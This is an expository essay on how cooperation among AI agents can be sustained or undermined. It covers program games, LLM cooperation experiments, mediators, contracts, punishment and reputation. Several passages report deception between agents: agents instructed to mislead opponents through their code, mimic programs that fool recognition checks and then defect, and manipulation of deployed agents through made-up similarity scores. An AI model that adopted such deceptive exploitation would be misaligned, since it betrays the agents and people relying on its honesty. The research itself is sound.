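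But checks don't have to be perfect, and Gauthier's condition gives the accuracy they need. Suppose genuine cooperators always recognise each other (*p* = 1) and a mimic gets past the check with probability *q*. When nearly everyone is a cooperator, the condition is *q* < 2/3, so a check that catches just over a third of mimics stops them spreading. When cooperators are a tenth of the population, the check has to catch more than five sixths of mimics. These figures assume that mimics don't improve with practice, but people who make money from mimics would presumably improve them.

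A program can also be exploited if it checks the wrong thing. *JustBot*, another of Barasz and colleagues' examples, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Among ordinary programs it behaves just as FairBot does, so it could replace FairBot by drift. But someone could then write a program that cooperates only with programs whose text exactly matches FairBot's. JustBot would cooperate with this program every time, and the program would defect and score 4.

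### Language models that read each other's code

Until recently, program games were studied almost entirely by theorists, who wrote the programs by hand. Language models can now read and write these programs. A model can predict the other program's likely behaviour by reading its code, instead of searching for a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes such models as approximate interpreters that could connect the theory of program equilibrium to practice.

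According to the same paper, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) did this first. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner began by testing how well models understand strategic code. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after they removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they also scrambled every other name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

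This accuracy is encouraging, and newer models are probably better. But the test leaves out the distinction that matters most for invasion, which is between agents that retaliate against defection and agents that don't. Tit for tat and always cooperate both cooperate for ten rounds with a cooperator, so both count as cooperative, and a model could score 100% without being able to tell them apart.

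Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, with one of three instructions. *Payoff maximisers* tried to score as much as possible. *Cooperative* agents tried to score well without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and *deceptive* agents could mislead opponents, including through the way they wrote their code. In each of ten stages, the agents saw their opponent's previous program, wrote a new one, and had it play ten rounds. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns a point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

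All three types scored best when their partner was a cooperative agent. The other two types exploited cooperative agents somewhat, but not severely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. The programs also read less of each other's code during play after the first stage. From then on, the agents mainly adapted between stages to what they had already seen, so the transparent game became largely an ordinary repeated one.

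Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics to see which types would last. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over whatever the initial mix of agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, so the outcome depended on the initial mix. They suggest that cooperative agents did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write as a program, while the Coin Game has no equally simple counterpart.

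This is useful evidence about how three given types compete, but it tells us little about the evolutionary objection. No new type could enter, so a neutral mutant could never make it easier for another mutant to invade. The agents also had a guarantee that the code they read was the code that ran.

### Similarity in place of source code

Two agents might have good reason to cooperate without seeing each other's code if they know that they think alike. Howard argued in 1988 that two rational human players in the same position should expect to make the same choice, just as two good students doing the same sum get the same answer. They should therefore cooperate, since both cooperating is better than both defecting. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*.

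Whether an agent should cooperate because a similar agent is likely to make the same choice remains controversial. According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. According to *causal decision theory*, it should consider only what its choice causes, and cooperating doesn't cause the other agent to cooperate. The question has been largely academic for people, but it is more practical for AI agents because two of them may well run on the same model.

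Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, put this reasoning into a simple model. Each agent assumes that if it departs from the expected move, the other will depart in the same way with probability *b*. An agent that is supposed to cooperate then expects *b*P + (1 − *b*)T from defecting, so it should cooperate when

*b* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/3. That is also the level of assortment at which defectors can't invade even a population of unconditional cooperators. The two thresholds are alike because in both cases a cooperator is more likely than a defector to be facing cooperation. But unlike assortment, which describes who actually meets whom, *b* is a belief and may be wrong.

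Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent, from 0% to 100%, and had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma ten times at each level. When the models were told nothing about similarity, all except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. As the reported similarity rose, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. The theoretical threshold for cooperation with these payoffs was 50%.

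The other three models were less consistent. GPT-4o chose roughly at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, but went back to defecting as similarity approached 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even when told the similarity was 100%, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the opponent as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence.

The models that cooperated seem to have done so out of self-interest. Their reasoning rarely included concern for the other player. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding, from its tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models favour evidential decision theory more. If that trend continues, this form of cooperation could become more common.

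The reasoning behind it looks unreliable, though. In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues told the models where the similarity score came from. A score based on decision problems should matter much more to the decision to cooperate than one based on personal interests, but the models responded to both in nearly the same way. Some scores supposedly came from comparing coin tosses or rolls of a die. Only two of the five models in this experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, generally treated these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%.

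Models also overestimated how similar they were to others. Different models often gave different answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from those answers, the models almost always defected and achieved under 2% of the possible gain from cooperating. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the similarity scores were much higher, and the models achieved about 62% of the possible gain.

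To an evolutionary theorist, the similarity score is a handshake. It reflects how an agent answers moral questions or personality tests, which may be unrelated to how it plays the prisoner's dilemma. A mutant that differs from the residents only in defecting would get almost the same score as they do and receive a payoff of 4 from each of them. GPT-5.4 mini is already close to such a mutant, although nobody designed it to be one. It defects whatever the score, and on most of the tests its similarity to the other models was at least 62%, high enough for several of them to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could also manipulate deployed agents by making up scores.

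A similarity score would be safer if it depended on the decision at stake, because an agent then couldn't defect without looking different. Earlier theoretical work by Oesterheld and others assumed such a score, computed from the policies the players submit, but didn't say how to produce it. One of the tests that Kundu and colleagues described to the models came close, because it compared agents' choices in prisoner's dilemmas that included similarity scores. Most models gave it only slightly more weight than a personality test.

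## Changing the rules so that cooperation pays

Mimics can defeat agents that rely on recognising each other. A designer can avoid this problem by changing the payoff for each move so that agents can cooperate even if they are selfish and don't know each other.

Economists call this approach *mechanism design*. They take the players' aims as given and look for rules under which pursuing those aims leads to a good outcome. Suppose a seller wants an item to go to whoever values it most. If the seller asks everyone to state a value and gives the item to whoever names the highest, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. If the winner has to pay the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding their true value, because their own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Such rules are *incentive-compatible*, meaning that the behaviour the designer wants is also in each player's interest.

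Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) argue in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that AI agents need rules of this kind. A manufacturer can program a self-driving car's goals but not what its users want.

A *cooperation mechanism* adds something to an existing game, whereas an auctioneer designs the whole game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such a mechanism: players must still be able to make every move they could make before, and the mechanism can't bring in payoffs from outside, which rules out a government subsidy for cooperating. Some familiar remedies meet these conditions but don't help. If players can only talk beforehand, or one of them commits to a move first, or a third party merely recommends moves, defecting still gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

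### A mediator that plays for both sides

A *mediator*, as Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) use the term, is a reliable party that plays on behalf of any agent that asks it to. It can't stop other agents from playing for themselves. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for its clients if both players delegate to it, and will defect for a client whose partner hasn't delegated. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma becomes:

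| Payoff to the row player | vs cooperate | vs defect | vs delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 4 | 1 | 3 |

In a population of delegators, delegating earns 3, defecting earns 1 and cooperating directly earns 0. Delegating is therefore a strict equilibrium and has no neutral mutants.

Repetition alone can't achieve this. When everyone cooperates, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation do equally well, because each agent has to do its own retaliating and there is nothing to retaliate against. Here the mediator retaliates instead. An agent that delegates can't be too trusting, because it no longer chooses the move.

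Delegators spread among defectors as easily as the exact-copy program does, because both earn the same payoffs. But two agents with completely different code can both delegate, so a software update doesn't make old and new versions defect against each other.

The protection lasts only while the mediator is working. Among delegators, what an agent would do on its own doesn't affect its payoff, so that behaviour can drift. After a long period without outages, many agents might cooperate unconditionally when acting without the mediator, and an outage would leave them open to any defector.

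Choosing the mediator's plan is harder for a larger group. Suppose three agents each have 1 to keep or contribute, and a common fund doubles the contributions and splits the total equally among all three. If all three delegate and the mediator contributes for them, each gets 2. If one stays out, a mediator that does its best for the remaining two will still contribute for them, since they then get 1.33 each instead of 1. But the outsider gets 2.33, more than the 2 it would get by joining. To keep everyone in, the mediator has to threaten to contribute nothing unless all three join, even though carrying out the threat would hurt its own clients.

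Ivanov and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained mediators and agents together by reinforcement learning. Agents sometimes refused to join a mediator whose only goal was to maximise total welfare, in some cases to exploit the agents that had joined. The researchers responded by adding constraints to the mediator's training that made joining worthwhile. Mediators also had more power when agents had to commit for several steps at a time.

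### A contract that compensates the cooperator

A contract lets the agents choose their own moves, then transfers payoffs between them. Suppose whenever one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector must pay the cooperator 2. The defector then keeps 4 − 2 = 2, and the cooperator ends with 0 + 2 = 2.

| Payoff to the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 2 |
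| **Defect** | 2 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns 1 more than defecting whatever the other player does, whereas in the original game it earned 1 less. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant, and the cooperators' share of the population grows from any starting level. Even a lone cooperator among defectors earns 2 while the defectors earn 1.

Unconditional cooperators no longer help defectors invade in this game, because a defector that meets one earns only 2. The contract deters defection, as retaliation does in the repeated game, so it doesn't matter whether the agents have kept the ability to retaliate. Once everyone cooperates, the contract requires no payments.

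Any payment above 1 is enough if the enforcer catches every defection. If it catches a defection with probability *q*, the expected payment has to exceed 1, so the payment itself has to exceed 1/*q*. A payment of 2 therefore works as long as the enforcer catches more than half of defections. If it catches one in ten, the payment has to be above 10, and an agent may not have that much.

### When signing is optional

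That argument assumes that the contract binds everyone. If it instead takes effect only when both agents sign, a careful agent would sign, then cooperate if its partner has also signed and defect if its partner has refused. Two careful agents get 3 each, and an agent that refuses to sign and then defects gets 1 against a careful agent. This version of the contract therefore looks as safe as the mediator.

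However, the careful agent has a neutral mutant, the trusting agent, which signs and then cooperates whether or not its partner has signed. While everyone signs, the two types behave identically and both earn 3, so trusting agents can spread by drift. An agent that refuses to sign and defects earns 4 from each trusting agent and 1 from each careful one, so it can invade once trusting agents exceed 2/3 of the population, the same threshold as for FairBot.

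Making the contract optional therefore makes indirect invasion possible again. A mediator prevents this because it decides how to treat an agent that stays out, and it never becomes more lenient. A designer can protect a contract in the same way by requiring agents to sign it before they enter the marketplace, so that signers never have to deal with an agent that refused.

### Promises that backfire

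Self-interested agents also may not write a good contract. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, people who affect each other's interests will reach an efficient agreement. Jackson and Wilkie tested this idea in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, in print 2005), using games where each player can make binding promises of payment before play begins. The outcome can still be inefficient, even though everyone knows all the payoffs and promising is free.

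In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 0, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner loses 1. If each player promises the other 2 for cooperating, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But a player can do better by instead promising to pay the other slightly more than 1 for each act of cooperation, including its own. The payment is just enough to persuade the other player to cooperate. The player who made the promise would also have to pay for its own cooperation, so it defects and ends up with almost 3, while the other gets almost nothing.

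This trick amounts to buying a partner's cooperation while defecting. The buyer pays P − S and is left with T − (P − S), which beats mutual cooperation when T − R is greater than P − S. If T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 1 and 0, the buyer gets 3, the same as from cooperating, and Jackson and Wilkie show that unilateral promises can then support cooperation. With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the buyer gets 4, which is more than cooperating gives. Tewolde and colleagues overstate the result when they write that such promises can't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because it depends on the payoffs.

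Promises can even spoil a game that already had a good equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other. The best outcome for the pair is that driver 1 swerves and gets 1 while driver 2 goes straight and gets 2. But driver 1 can promise to pay driver 2 20 if that happens. Swerving is then so expensive for driver 1 that it will certainly go straight, so driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 gets 2 and driver 2 gets 0, without driver 1 having to pay the 20.

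In a two-player game, one player can cancel the other's commitment to pay by promising to hand the money back. Jackson and Wilkie show that mutual cooperation becomes possible again if a third player with no stake in the game can hold a deposit. Another solution is to let players reject each other's offers. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) reports that Ellingsen and Paltseva extended Jackson and Wilkie's model to contracts that the other player must sign or reject.

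Geffner and colleagues propose making promises gradually. In each round, players may add promises only up to a small cap, and another round follows only if everyone agrees. In their example, two players start at an equilibrium where each gets 0, and they could reach an outcome worth 10 to one and −3 to the other. The player who gains promises the other 1 more in each of six rounds, which changes the division to 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, the promising stops and both return to the old equilibrium. The cap keeps each round of promises too small to upset that equilibrium, so the threat to return to it remains credible.

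They proved that, except in a few degenerate cases, this procedure can reach any division of the largest possible total that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. It resembles disarmament talks in which each side gives up a few weapons at a time so that neither is ever badly exposed.

### Who enforces the rules, and who pays

Jackson and Wilkie assume that promises are binding, and mention reputation, deposits and courts as ways of making them so. The contract above requires someone who can observe the moves and take money from a defector. A mediator requires less, since it only has to control the moves that agents hand over to it. But agents must trust it to follow its announced plan, and its operator may have interests of its own.

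The operator will also want to cover its costs. At the payoffs used here, each agent gains 2 when both cooperate instead of defecting, so agents with no alternative would accept any fee below 2 per encounter. An operator without competitors could therefore keep most of the benefit of cooperation.

Enforceable contracts can also serve bad ends. Jackson and Wilkie consider two firms that would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit. Each firm can promise to pay its rival half of the monopoly profit if it undercuts the monopoly price. Neither firm then gains by undercutting, so both can keep prices high. This cooperation comes at their customers' expense, and a platform that enforces every contract its agents agree on would enforce these promises too.

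### Punishment and second-order free riders

Without an outside enforcer, the agents have to punish defectors themselves. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, but everyone benefits from the cooperation it maintains. A *second-order free rider* cooperates but leaves the punishing to others.

People can make such a system work, at least for a while. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach put 84 people into groups of 12 for 30 rounds. Each round, participants chose between a community where members could punish and reward each other and one where they couldn't, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a common fund. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within each community. Each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. Participants were reluctant to join the punishing community at first, as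 Giberson (2006) reported, but by the last round about 93% had chosen it. Its members contributed an average of 19.3 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other community, and they also earned more.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five cities, the result met all their criteria for a successful replication. It was weaker in Warsaw and in Oxford, where only 64% ended up in the punishing community.

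These experiments show that people will sometimes adopt rules that restrain them, but they provide little evidence about drift. In the last round, members of the original punishing community earned 51.4 tokens each, out of a possible 52 with full contributions and no punishment, so there was hardly any punishment by then. A second-order free rider would have earned as much as a committed punisher, and nobody could have told them apart.

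In the model that Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) present in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, if everyone contributes, second-order free riders, who contribute but do not help punish defectors, can spread by neutral drift until defectors can invade unpunished. Tit for tat breaks down in the same way when unconditional cooperators spread.

Their remedy is to make people pay for punishment in advance. In *peer punishment*, individuals fine defectors after the event, so no one can tell who is willing to punish until someone defects. In *pool punishment*, people first pay into a fund that fines defectors, much as taxpayers support a police force. Others can see who hasn't paid even when there are no defectors, so the fund can fine second-order free riders too.

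In the model, a population of 100 played in groups of five. Each contribution of 1 tripled in value and was split among the other four members, so full cooperation earned everyone 2. Peer punishers lost 0.7 for each fine they imposed, and pool punishers put 0.7 into the fund every time they played. Players could also opt out and earn 1. They copied strategies that earned more, and only rarely tried a new one at random.

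When the pool fined only defectors, pool punishers made up one seventh of the population in the long run, because second-order free riders avoided the fee. When it fined second-order free riders as well, pool punishers took over completely. Peer punishers didn't need this extra measure and made up about 94% of the population when there was no pool. Only slow drift could displace them, but cooperation still broke down from time to time and had to start again. When the two systems competed, pool punishment won only if it also fined second-order free riders. Pool punishers then earned 1.3 each, compared with 2 in a society of peer punishers. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

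Both kinds of punishment emerged only when players could opt out. When participation was compulsory, everyone ended up defecting. If everyone defects, they all get 0, so players who can opt out leave to earn 1 elsewhere. Once most have left, a few contributors can start again and earn 2 from each other, which gives punishers another chance to spread.

*Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) reports that in earlier models, pool punishment rarely emerged in very large populations, even with the option to leave. It shows that a fund that rewards cooperation can lead to pool punishment and then disappear. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* argues that punishment can evolve without any other mechanism if agents punish defectors and second-order free riders in the right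 proportion.

A designer can worry less about how the institution emerges, since a platform can start with the fund in place and collect the fee when agents join. People seem willing to accept such an arrangement. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most participants chose pool punishment over peer punishment when second-order free riders could also be fined, although it cost them money even when nobody defected.

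### Reputation

Refusing to cooperate with agents that have a bad record is a sanction that involves a smaller loss for the agent imposing it. This can work even if two agents never meet twice, as long as each can see how the other has treated earlier partners and both expect to keep playing with others.

A record of past moves can discourage agents from punishing defectors, because the punishment is itself recorded as a defection. Suppose agent A exploits B, and C then punishes A by defecting against it. An agent that later meets C and sees only C's own moves can't tell C from a cheat. If it defects against C, then C loses out for having punished A, whereas cooperating with A would have kept C's record clean. *Higher-order information* solves this by also showing whom C was playing against, what that partner had done before, and so on. Agents can then follow a rule known as *standing*, under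 which an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing.

Researchers haven't settled how much of this information a reputation system should include. In theory, it helps deal with second-order free riders, but people seem to rely on simpler rules. It also doesn't remove the neutral mutants, because if nobody defects, every record is clean, and an agent that would cooperate with a known cheat looks the same as one that wouldn't.

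### What language models do with these rules

Tewolde and colleagues made the first comparison of several cooperation mechanisms using the same AI agents. They began with a theorem about repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. If a finite game with simultaneous moves has an outcome that is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium, each of the four mechanisms can produce those better payoffs in a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. This means that each player's plan is a best reply from every point in the game, so no plan relies on a threat that the player would not want to carry out. For repetition and reputation, the game must be likely enough to continue, and the reputation system must include higher-order information.

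The proof resembles the one for grim trigger, in which everyone plays for the better outcome and returns to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. With mediation, the mediator carries out this threat. The contract in the proof instead makes each player pay a large sum to everyone who keeps to the agreement.

The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. If everyone always defects and rejects any contract on offer, no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. This equilibrium is fragile under the mediator described earlier, because agents who delegate do as well as defectors when they meet defectors, and better when they meet each other. A contract that binds everyone eliminates the equilibrium, but it survives in CoopEval's version because agents can turn the contract down.

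To find out what happens in practice, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which they counted as two models. They told each of these six to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- In a public goods game, three players decided whether to contribute to a common fund.
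- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each gained by slightly undercutting the other's price.
- In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal. In the repeated and reputation games, agents saw what had happened in the previous three rounds, and each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another. One version of the reputation system showed only a partner's own recent games, while the other also showed the games of that partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn.

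The experiments produced more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics. They couldn't do this for reputation, where partners change every round.

| Mechanism | Equal shares of all six models | After selection |
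|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Reputation, own record only** | 0.321 | – |
| **Reputation, with higher-order information** | 0.227 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection removed it. With a mechanism, selection instead raised cooperation close to its maximum. The models' explanations for their choices usually referred to their own payoffs and what the other players would probably do, so they seem to have cooperated because the rules rewarded it.

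The mechanisms performed differently even though the theorem treats them alike. Repetition recovered about three quarters of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma but only about a third in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Reputation did worse, and the extra information that helps in theory made its results worse. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared far more often in the models' output under reputation than under the other mechanisms. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

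In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that agents do better when they can easily see what a mechanism changes. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret its partner's history before acting on it. He also cautions that the ranking applies to these particular versions of the mechanisms. The reputation system gave agents no way to agree on a shared norm such as standing, and the vote may have helped mediation and contracts by getting everyone to agree on one proposal.

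The models were fairly good at writing rules for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the contracts they proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other player did, and sometimes better. One good proposal was usually enough, because the other models voted for it. Mediation lagged behind contracts at first, largely because GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. The gap closed once selection had made those two models less common.

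Contracts didn't always share the gains fairly. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. The Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had cooperated. These averages varied a lot between repetitions, but they show that a high total can include a transfer from generous agents to others. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

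The figures after selection show that the right rules can make selection favour cooperation, but they don't fully answer the evolutionary objection. Like Axelrod's simulated generations, the replicator dynamics introduced no new competitors. They only changed the shares of six models, and no model could spread by chance, so they couldn't produce an indirect invasion.

The payoffs suggest that a test admitting newcomers would matter most for repetition. Its score of 0.992 is the least secure, because an agent that never retaliates would earn as much as the models that sustain that score. CoopEval's contracts take effect only if everyone accepts them, so an agent that accepts and then cooperates even with those who refuse could also spread by drift. Neither kind of agent could spread this way under a mediator that defects for its client whenever the other player declines to use it.

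## Designed cooperators placed among people

A designer can also change who is in the population without changing the rules. Suppose people play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and copy whoever earns more, so that defection spreads among them. The designer then adds agents that keep the same strategy whatever they earn. Because these agents never copy anyone, no other strategy can displace them. The important question is how many people they can lead to cooperate, and for how long.

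Researchers call this mixture a *hybrid population*. Their models contain a fixed share of programmed agents, along with people who occasionally compare their payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy. Researchers focus on the long-run level of cooperation among the people alone, because adding 20 cooperating agents to 80 defecting people raises overall cooperation to 20% without changing what any of the people do.

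### Helping everyone or only cooperators

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of agent in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*. *Samaritan* agents always cooperate. *Discriminating* agents cooperate with people who cooperate and defect against people who defect, so they must know in advance what their partner will do.

In the model, a person copies another player with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other player earns and β is the *strength of selection*. If the other player earns 1 more, the person copies them 52% of the time at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. When β is low, people pay little attention to payoffs and copy almost at random.

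Discriminating agents increase the payoff from cooperating relative to defecting. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator earns 1 less than a defector when meeting a person, but 2 more when meeting a discriminating agent. If a share α of the population are discriminating agents, the cooperator's overall advantage is 2α − (1 − α), or 3α − 1. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors once discriminating agents exceed one third of the population.

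Samaritans can encourage cooperation only by example. A defector earns 4 from a Samaritan and a cooperator earns 3, so defecting earns 1 more however many Samaritans there are. But people sometimes copy a Samaritan despite its lower payoff, and Samaritans never copy defectors. For a very large population, the equation used by Booker and colleagues implies that everyone ends up cooperating if the share of Samaritans is above 1 − e^(−β).

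| Strength of selection (β) | Samaritans needed | Discriminating agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 10% | 33% |
| **1** | 63% | 33% |
| **5** | 99% | 33% |

Calculations for populations of 100 people showed the same pattern. At β = 0.1, Samaritans produced more cooperation than discriminating agents, even when there were fewer Samaritans. At high values of β, discriminating agents produced more. In simulations on two kinds of network, a grid and a network with a few highly connected members, Samaritans also raised cooperation a great deal under weak selection and very little under strong selection.

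Both kinds of agent would probably do worse in practice. If discriminating agents misjudge one partner in ten, the share needed rises from 33% to 42%. If people are unwilling to copy machines, Samaritans have no effect on human cooperation.

### Leaving the contributing to the machines

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) studied groups of five players. Each player can contribute 1 to a common fund, which multiplies the contributions by *r* and splits the total equally. A contributor gets back *r*/5 from their own contribution, so a selfish player contributes only if *r* is above 5.

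Researchers simulated 1,024 players over 10,000 generations and replaced some of each player's four partners with agents. They tested three policies for the agents.

Agents that always contributed left the threshold at 5. They made the fund larger for everyone, but each player still got back only *r*/5 of each unit from their own contribution.

Letting players control the agents didn't help either. Each player had one probability of contributing and another that set how often the agents around it contributed, and selection acted on both. Players evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own money, because the agents' contributions cost the players nothing. Similarly, a driver joining a busy road loses nothing when a self-driving car waits to let them in.

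The policy that worked was to have agents mirror the player. If a share ρ of the four partners are mirroring agents, a player who contributes brings in another 4ρ contributions. Contributing then pays if

*r*(1 + 4ρ)/5 ≥ 1, that is, if *r* ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

The threshold falls to 2.5 when a quarter of the partners are mirroring agents and to about 1.7 when half are. If all of them are, a player does better by contributing whenever *r* is above 1, so there is no longer a dilemma. The simulation results matched this formula.

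Mirroring would be less powerful in most real groups than the formula suggests. In each simulated game, Hintze and Adami counted only one player's payoff, and every agent mirrored that player. An agent in a group with several people can't mirror all of them if they make different choices. With four people and one agent, the formula gives a threshold of 2.5. If the agent copies one of the four at random, each person controls only a quarter of its contribution on average, and the threshold rises to 4.

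### Agents that act on reputation

A discriminating agent needs some way to judge its partners, such as a record of their past behaviour. Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population of 100 in which everyone has a public reputation. A person's strategy can be to always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate only with those who have a good reputation. A player who cooperates gives up 1 unit of payoff and the other player gains 2, with a small chance of error.

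Without agents, most people defected. Replacing four of the 100 people with discriminating agents greatly increased cooperation under three of the four rules tested for assigning reputations. When the benefit was only 1.1 times the cost, two of those rules required about 15 agents. These numbers are far below the one third required in the one-shot game because people could become discriminating too. The agents only had to give discriminating a higher payoff than defecting for people to start imitating discriminators.

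Under the fourth rule, called *shunning*, players have a good reputation only if they cooperated with someone who also had one. Discriminating agents did little to raise cooperation under this rule unless everyone always regarded them as good. Under the other three rules, small numbers of agents that everyone always regarded as bad raised cooperation, but larger numbers lowered it again.

Agents that always cooperated had little effect on people's behaviour, but agents that always defected quickly destroyed existing cooperation, even when its benefits were high. Because designed agents are exempt from selection, harmful ones are protected as well as helpful ones. People who are less well-meaning may also add agents to a population.

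Reputation works less well when people form their own opinions instead of relying on a shared record, because someone who refuses to help a cheat looks like a cheat to anyone who thought the cheat was honest. In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) found that people without a shared record hardly cooperated under three of the same four rules.

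They then had people spend some of their interactions with a single discriminating agent, which nobody copied. Cooperation rose under all four rules, but under two of them it rose only when people interacted with the agent often. The agent helped people who cooperated and made it easier to distinguish them from defectors. An agent that helped everyone reduced cooperation under two of the rules.

When people met the discriminating agent often enough, most of them stopped judging others and cooperated unconditionally. Pires and Santos describe this as delegating discrimination to the agent. This delegation works while the agent is there, but it leaves people less able to deal with defectors on their own.

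### How many agents to place in a network, and where

People mostly interact with a limited set of neighbours, and cooperators can do better in such networks by forming clusters. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, studied what happens when agents occupy some positions in the network. In their model, people copy neighbours who earn more but don't copy agents.

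Discriminating agents match their neighbour's move, while neutral agents give their neighbours nothing, whatever they do. Without agents, people with four neighbours each and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 defect more than half the time in the long run. According to the formula that Fu and colleagues derived, cooperation rises above half once discriminating agents fill one ninth of the positions, or neutral agents fill one third.

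Neutral agents help cooperation by reducing the number of people each person interacts with, which makes it easier for cooperators to form clusters and harder for defectors to reach them.

However, too many agents can reduce cooperation. In simulations with 800 positions, where the benefit of cooperating was 3.5 times the cost, cooperation peaked when agents filled between 40% and 50% of the network. Beyond that, agents increasingly separated people from one another. Cooperation then had fewer ways to spread, because people had fewer other people to copy, and those surrounded entirely by agents had none.

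A designer would therefore need almost as many agents as people to get the most cooperation in this example. The formulas also assume very weak selection. The simulations used β = 0.002, so payoffs only slightly influenced whom people copied. The best share could differ if people responded more strongly to payoffs.

There is less evidence about where to put the agents. Fu and colleagues placed them at random in their main analysis. They also tried putting language-model agents at highly connected positions, but left the choice of the best positions to future research. Booker and colleagues suspected that well-connected positions could make a large difference, but had not tested this.

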